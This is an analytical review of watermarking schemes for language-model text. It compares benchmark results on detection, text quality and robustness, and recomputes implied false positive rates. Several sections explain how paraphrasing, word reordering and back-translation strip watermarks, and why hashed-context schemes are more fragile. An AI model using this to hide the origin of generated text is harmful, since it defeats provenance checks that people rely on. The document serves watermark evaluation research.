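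WaterMax does not change the model's probabilities. The model generates several drafts of each short passage, and the program keeps the draft that scores highest under a secret key. With 16 passages and 10 drafts of each, Giboulot and Furon detected nearly all marked texts from Llama 3 8B at a false positive rate of one in a million, with almost no rise in perplexity. Text marked with the green-list scheme at δ = 3 had clearly higher perplexity, yet its watermark was much harder to detect. On Phi-3-mini, a model with more entropy, every scheme was easy to detect, but the green-list scheme again reduced quality more than WaterMax did. WaterMax needs more computing time, about 30 minutes for the 296 texts compared with 6 for the other schemes.

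Giboulot and Furon borrowed MarkMyWords' three writing tasks and its advice to set γ at 0.5. They tested δ = 2 and δ = 3, and argue that these values favour the green-list scheme because they let it damage the text. However, Piet and colleagues had found δ = 5 best at low temperatures. Giboulot and Furon also made the green-list scheme hash six previous tokens, a window that suits WaterMax. Piet and colleagues recommend one to three, because longer windows make the watermark weaker and easier to remove. These choices probably overstate WaterMax's lead in robustness, but they don't explain its lead in quality as easily.

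Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. The program draws candidate tokens from the model, and those that score highest on secret functions advance. Matches between two candidates preserve the model's average distribution for each token, while larger matches give a stronger signal but distort that distribution. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) compared the distorting version with the green-list scheme, which they call Soft Red List, and found SynthID-Text easier to detect.

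Their set-up is the cleanest of the four because both methods used the same hash of four previous tokens and treated repeated contexts the same way, so the comparison isolates how each one draws a token. Google has a commercial stake in the result, since it uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. The paper's best-known evidence on quality, a live test with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, used the version that preserves the distribution, not the one that beat the green-list scheme.

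Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Watermark*, keep the green lists but train a small network to decide which tokens to mark. It tends to skip punctuation and conjunctions and to mark adjectives and adverbs, which are easier to replace. They applied it to the green-list scheme and to Unigram, at γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, and tested texts of about 200 tokens from two older models. Every method in this table was almost perfectly detectable before any attack:

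| Method | Perplexity, OPT-6.7B | Perplexity, GPT-J-6B | Caught after paraphrase, OPT-6.7B | Caught after paraphrase, GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 20.5 | 16.5 | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| Green-list with selection | 13.6 | 11.7 | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Unigram | 17.7 | 13.0 | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Unigram with selection | 13.6 | 9.6 | 95.4% | 92.6% |

The paraphrase figures are measured at a 10% false positive rate, which is too high for most uses. Selection lowered perplexity by about a third for the green-list scheme, but on OPT-6.7B it also made the watermark easier to remove. Wang and colleagues also varied δ from 1 to 3.5, and their method kept its advantage over the plain scheme, so the result does not depend on one setting. Unigram beats the plain green-list scheme on both models here, although it came last in WaterBench, which used far more extreme settings.

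Perplexity may exaggerate the gain. In the sample that Wang and colleagues print, their text has a perplexity of 15.2, against 20.9 for the plain scheme, yet it includes the phrase "fresh, affordable, fresh, handmade, affordable gifts". Piet and colleagues rejected perplexity as a measure because of this kind of repetition. Selection also loses a practical advantage of the original scheme, because the detector has to run the language model to work out which tokens carry the mark.

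The most recent of these comparisons, *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026), studies watermarks as a way to prove that a service is running a copied model. The owner trains the watermark into the model's weights so that it appears only in one area, such as answers in French, and then tests about 1,000 answers together. At γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, the plain green-list watermark cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a French benchmark only from 64% to 61%. But on open-ended stories, a GPT-5 judge's rating fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10, and perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3. At δ = 2, perplexity still more than doubled, and at δ = 1, the signal was too weak.

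Hwang and colleagues' "near-tie" variant gives the bonus only to green tokens whose logits are close to that of the model's first choice. At δ = 4, one version raised perplexity by 2% and remained easy to detect across the pooled answers. They tried 12 settings of their variant and only three of the plain scheme, which gave the variant more chances to look good. When they spread a signal of the same strength over randomly chosen green tokens, perplexity rose by 11%, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. The variant is no replacement for the green-list scheme on single texts, though, because the version with the 2% rise fell short of z = 4 at 256 tokens.

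## Fixed settings and edited text: MarkLLM and WaterPark

MarkLLM runs each scheme at one configuration and measures detection, robustness and quality separately. Unlike WaterBench and MarkMyWords, it does not equalise detection or quality across schemes. Pan and colleagues built it mainly as a toolkit, because researchers had released their schemes as separate programs with different interfaces, which were laborious to compare.

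### Nine schemes in one code base

MarkLLM divides its schemes into a "KGW family", which changes the logits, and a "Christ family", which changes how the program draws a token. The exponential and Kuditipudi schemes make up the Christ family. The KGW family has seven members: the green-list scheme, Unigram and five variants. Four of the variants matter here:

- SWEET marks only tokens where the model is uncertain, mainly to protect code.
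- EWD marks text just as the green-list scheme does, but its detector gives more weight to high-entropy tokens.
- UPV uses one neural network to pick green tokens and another to detect the mark.
- SIR bases its bonuses on the meaning of the preceding text, which a paraphrase should mostly preserve.

The toolkit has twelve evaluation tools. Two calculate detection rates, five edit the text and five measure its quality.

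In the main test, Llama-7B continued 200 web texts from C4 by 200 tokens each, and the original human-written texts served as unmarked examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught every text from the green-list, Unigram and exponential schemes, and 94% of those from the weakest scheme. These results are too close to rank the leading schemes, since the difference between 100% and 99.5% is a single text. They also don't show whether a scheme uses a larger bias than it needs, which would lower text quality without raising the detection rate in this test.

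### Quality at a single setting

To assess quality, Pan and colleagues measured perplexity and word variety on the web texts. They also used a small model to translate German into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one. For code, they used the model StarCoder on 100 programming problems.

| Scheme | Perplexity | Word variety | BLEU | Problems solved |
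|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 8.5 | 31.8 | 43 |
| Green-list | 13.6 | 8.0 | 28.2 | 34 |
| EWD | 13.4 | 8.2 | 28.2 | 34 |
| SWEET | 13.7 | 8.1 | 28.2 | 37 |
| UPV | 10.6 | 7.7 | 28.3 | 37 |
| Unigram | 13.7 | 7.2 | 26.1 | 32 |
| Exponential | 19.6 | 8.2 | – | 20 |
| Kuditipudi | 21.6 | 9.0 | – | 14 |

EWD marks text in the same way as the green-list scheme, so the small gaps between them in perplexity and word variety probably reflect chance. Judged against those gaps, SWEET and Unigram tie with the green-list scheme on perplexity, while UPV does better, perhaps because it gives its bonus only to tokens that the model already ranks highly. SWEET's advantage on code is only three problems out of 100, too few to mean much.

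With the exponential scheme, the model solves fewer than half as many problems as it does without a watermark, and its text has more than twice the perplexity. This is unexpected because the scheme should give each token its usual probability on average. The unmarked and green-list texts may have been produced with less random sampling, such as a lower temperature. That is a more likely cause than repetition, the exponential scheme's known weakness, which normally lowers perplexity. If the sampling did differ, the table compares sampling settings as well as watermarks, and part of the green-list scheme's lead over the exponential scheme comes from those settings.

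### The false positives behind the robustness scores

MarkLLM's results for edited text need more care to interpret. Pan and colleagues chose the detection threshold separately for each scheme and type of edit, so the false positive rate can differ from one result to the next. They picked the threshold that gave the best F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that carry the mark. For edited text, they report the true positive rate and F1 but not the false positive rate.

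The missing rate follows from the other two, because the test used equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts. If t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f), so f = 2t/F1 − t − 1.

After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, the green-list scheme had t = 0.835 and F1 = 0.803:

f = 1.670/0.803 − 1.835 ≈ 0.24

Unigram had t = 0.901 and F1 = 0.932:

f = 1.802/0.932 − 1.901 ≈ 0.03

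The same calculation gives these rates for other schemes and for the paraphrasing model Dipper:

| Scheme | Caught after GPT-3.5 | Implied false positives | Caught after Dipper | Implied false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 83.5% | 24% | 86.0% | 33% |
| Unigram | 90.1% | 3% | 87.5% | 5% |
| SIR | 89.1% | 4% | 89.4% | 9% |
| Exponential | 76.3% | 21% | 74.0% | 13% |
| Kuditipudi | 87.2% | 10% | 84.5% | 12% |

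The green-list scheme's true-positive rate seems to trail Unigram's by 7 points after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 and by less than 2 after paraphrasing by Dipper. But it gets that close only by flagging a quarter to a third of human-written texts. If 100 of 1,000 essays were watermarked and then paraphrased by GPT-3.5, the detector would catch about 84 of them and wrongly flag about 220 of the 900 human-written essays.

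At a stricter threshold, the gap would be much wider. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, then at a false positive rate of 1% the green-list scheme would catch about 25% of the texts paraphrased by GPT-3.5, and Unigram about 79%. These are rough estimates, because real scores won't fit that assumption exactly.

### WaterPark: the same false positive rate for every scheme

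WaterPark avoids the problem by fixing the false positive rate at 1% throughout. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark under Fire*, tested it with three models and five kinds of text. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-14B, which summarised the findings of research papers. These are the shares of marked texts that the detectors caught:

| Scheme | Unedited | Synonyms | Reordered words | Heavy paraphrase | Back-translation |
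|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 99.3% | 88.7% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Green-list text, EWD detector | 99.5% | 89.4% | 65.0% | 57.3% | 45.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 91.9% | 41.5% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 97.6% | 92.9% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Exponential | 99.6% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Kuditipudi | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 97.8% |

Back-translation, here from English into French and back, removes most of the green-list scheme's detections but few of Unigram's. SynthID-Text, which also hashes previous tokens, behaves almost exactly like the green-list scheme, so its advantage in detecting unedited text gives it little protection against editing.

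The EWD detector doubles the green-list scheme's detection rate after back-translation without changing how the model writes, so part of the scheme's weakness comes from simply counting green tokens. However, EWD needs the language model to estimate entropy. UPV, which had the lowest perplexity in MarkLLM, caught only 40% of unedited texts here.

Some of the results are noisy. When Liang and colleagues placed marked passages inside human-written text, Unigram's detector caught 86% of the documents in which one passage made up a tenth of the text, but only 71% when it made up a quarter, even though a larger share of marked text should make detection easier. Small differences in the table above probably mean little, but the gap between 22% and 92% is too large to dismiss as noise.

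That gap does, however, depend on the model:

| Model and texts | Scheme | Unedited | Heavy paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, web text | Green-list | 99.2% | 85.8% | 65.2% |
| OPT-1.3B, web text | Unigram | 96.4% | 91.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, web text | Green-list | 89.6% | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3, web text | Unigram | 81.4% | 63.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, paper summaries | Green-list | 99.3% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
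| Qwen2.5-14B, paper summaries | Unigram | 99.3% | 87.7% | 92.1% |

Unigram survives heavy paraphrase better than the green-list scheme on all three models. After back-translation, the two tie on OPT, and Unigram leads only modestly on Llama 3.

Liang and colleagues overstate their findings when they describe the robustness ranking as consistent across models and datasets. The Kuditipudi scheme's detection rate after back-translation was 98% on Qwen, 15% on OPT and 1% on Llama 3. They also call the scheme especially vulnerable to translation, which fits the results for the two smaller models but contradicts the main results.

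Unigram's robustness has limits too. A single round of paraphrasing by ChatGPT brought every scheme's detection rate below 30%, though Liang and colleagues consider such a capable paraphraser outside their main threat model. In MarkLLM, Unigram's detector caught 90% of texts that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, so paraphrasing tests vary widely in difficulty.

### Why a fixed list survives editing

When the green-list scheme hashes one previous token, each token's colour depends on the token itself and the one before it, so replacing one token can change two colours, compared with only one under Unigram.

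Suppose an edit replaces tokens at random and leaves a share q of them untouched. Unigram keeps about q of its original z-score. The green-list scheme keeps about q², because both tokens in a pair have to survive. With a window of h previous tokens, the share falls to q^(h+1). If 70% of the tokens survive, a text that started at z = 8 ends up at these scores:

| Scheme | Share of signal left | z-score after editing |
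|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 70% | 5.6 |
| Green-list, one previous token | 49% | 3.9 |
| Green-list, four previous tokens | 17% | 1.3 |

Only Unigram still passes the usual threshold of 4. Reordering makes the contrast sharper. It changes a word's neighbours but not the word itself, so Unigram's green count stays almost the same. After reordering, the detection rates on Qwen were 93% for Unigram and 43% for the green-list scheme, which fits this explanation.

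Liang and colleagues present the two schemes as differing only in their use of context, but they also differ in γ, which is 0.25 for the green-list scheme and 0.5 for Unigram. Both use δ = 2. The difference in γ probably doesn't explain Unigram's lead. If the green tokens' share of the probability equals γ before the bias is added, the expected z-score of an unedited text of T tokens is about 1.07√T for the green-list scheme and 0.76√T for Unigram. The green-list scheme therefore has a stronger signal at first but loses more of it when the text is edited.

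How well a watermark survives editing depends on more than its use of context. The exponential scheme in WaterPark hashes three previous tokens, yet it withstands reordering and back-translation better than the green-list scheme. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger signal in each token. A text that starts far above the detection threshold can lose much of its signal and still be detected. On OPT, 20 tokens were enough to detect all of the exponential scheme's texts but only about half of Unigram's.

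### What the fixed list costs

A fixed list is easier for an observer to guess, and it disfavors the same words throughout a text. In MarkLLM, Unigram has the least varied vocabulary of the nine schemes and the lowest BLEU score of the seven that Pan and colleagues tested on translation. Its perplexity there is no worse than the green-list scheme's, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the damage.

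Unigram caught fewer unedited texts than the green-list scheme on OPT and Llama 3, and on two question-and-answer sets on Qwen (86% and 89%, against 93% for the green-list scheme on both). The lower γ may have helped the green-list scheme, and repeated words may also be a factor. Under a fixed list, a common word that happens to be green counts in every text that uses it, including human ones, so a detector needs a higher threshold to keep false positives at 1%.

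Unigram is therefore the better choice when people are likely to edit the text and nobody has much reason to work out its green list. For text that stays mostly unedited, these results give little reason to prefer it.

### Where WaterPark and MarkMyWords disagree

In *Mark My Words*, the first version of the MarkMyWords paper, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) found that a window of zero tokens, which is Unigram's design, lowered the quality of the green-list scheme's text but made the mark more resistant to tampering. Liang and colleagues attribute nearly the opposite finding to the MarkMyWords team, that Unigram is fragile because it ignores context, and claim to overturn it.

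The misreading may come from the same passage, where Piet and colleagues write that a window of zero generally leaves more than half of the texts without a detectable mark, which harms tamper resistance. That statement covers all the ways of drawing a token that they tested, but they then single out the green-list rule as an exception. The two benchmarks therefore agree that a fixed list is sturdier. They disagree about text quality. Piet and colleagues found that a fixed list lowered it, while Liang and colleagues place Unigram, like the green-list scheme, among the methods whose text stays close to the original.

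In MarkMyWords, translation into Russian and back usually failed to remove the mark, but in WaterPark, translation into French and back hid it in 78% of the green-list texts from Qwen. The false positive rates of 2% and 1% are too close to explain this disagreement, since they correspond to z-scores of 2.05 and 2.33.

Text length and bias are more plausible explanations for the difference. MarkMyWords allows texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and its best green-list settings at low temperatures use δ = 5, compared with δ = 2 in WaterPark. For the same share of green tokens, a text five times as long has a z-score more than twice as high, so it can lose half of its signal and still be detected. The two results come from different watermarks on different texts, and neither shows how often watermarks survive translation in general.

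A third study, *Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025), used the MarkLLM toolkit to test four schemes on OPT-1.3B with web text. The green-list scheme's AUC was 0.95 for unedited text, 0.80 after a paraphrase by Llama 3, and 0.52 after translation into French and back, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

WaterPark also used OPT-1.3B, web text and French, but its detector caught 65% of the green-list texts at a 1% false positive rate. That implies an AUC of at least 0.64, so the two results can't come from the same test. Liang and colleagues used a dedicated translation model, while Guo and colleagues used a multilingual version of Llama 3, which may rewrite more freely. The length of the texts may also have differed.

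### Quality without edits in two newer comparisons

Kieu Dang and colleagues compared seven schemes on four models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their 2025 paper, *SoK*, takes its short title from a common label for surveys in computer security ("systematization of knowledge") and is separate from the 2024 *SoK* that defines undetectable watermarks. Averaged over the four models, perplexity rose by these amounts:

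| Scheme | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Green-list | 20.6% |
| UPV | 37.1% |
| Unigram | 188.4% |
| SIR | 286.1% |
| EXP | 501.6% |

This is the green-list scheme's best result on quality in any of the benchmarks, but it has the same problem as MarkLLM's result. Dang's team did not tune the schemes to equal detection, so a small rise in perplexity may partly reflect a weak mark. The ranking also differs from MarkLLM's, where Unigram and the green-list scheme had almost the same perplexity and UPV did better than both.

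The perplexity figure for EXP, a method the paper credits to Kuditipudi and colleagues, looks especially doubtful as a measure of the watermark's effect. The unmarked texts have an average perplexity of only 3.35, which suggests they were sampled with little randomness. EXP preserves the model's probabilities, so a sixfold rise is hard to explain unless its texts were sampled with more randomness.

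On multiple-choice questions, the differences almost disappear. The green-list scheme lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, EXP by 0 to 2.3 and Unigram by 0.1 to 1.9. At least for these three schemes, these results only weakly support the claim in *SoK* that watermarks harm models too much for deployment.

Dang's team also warn that watermarks change numbers. In one example, economic growth is 2.5% in the unmarked text and 3.5% in the text with the green-list watermark. But both texts are made-up continuations of a news story. A second unmarked continuation could also have given a different number, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the watermark.

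Guo and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn unmarked texts into marked ones. The green-list scheme required the most edits (823), followed by EWD (600), an unbiased scheme (375) and SIR (127). These counts don't measure quality, since two good answers to one prompt can share few words. EWD and the green-list scheme mark text in the same way, so the 223-edit gap between them must come from chance or different settings.
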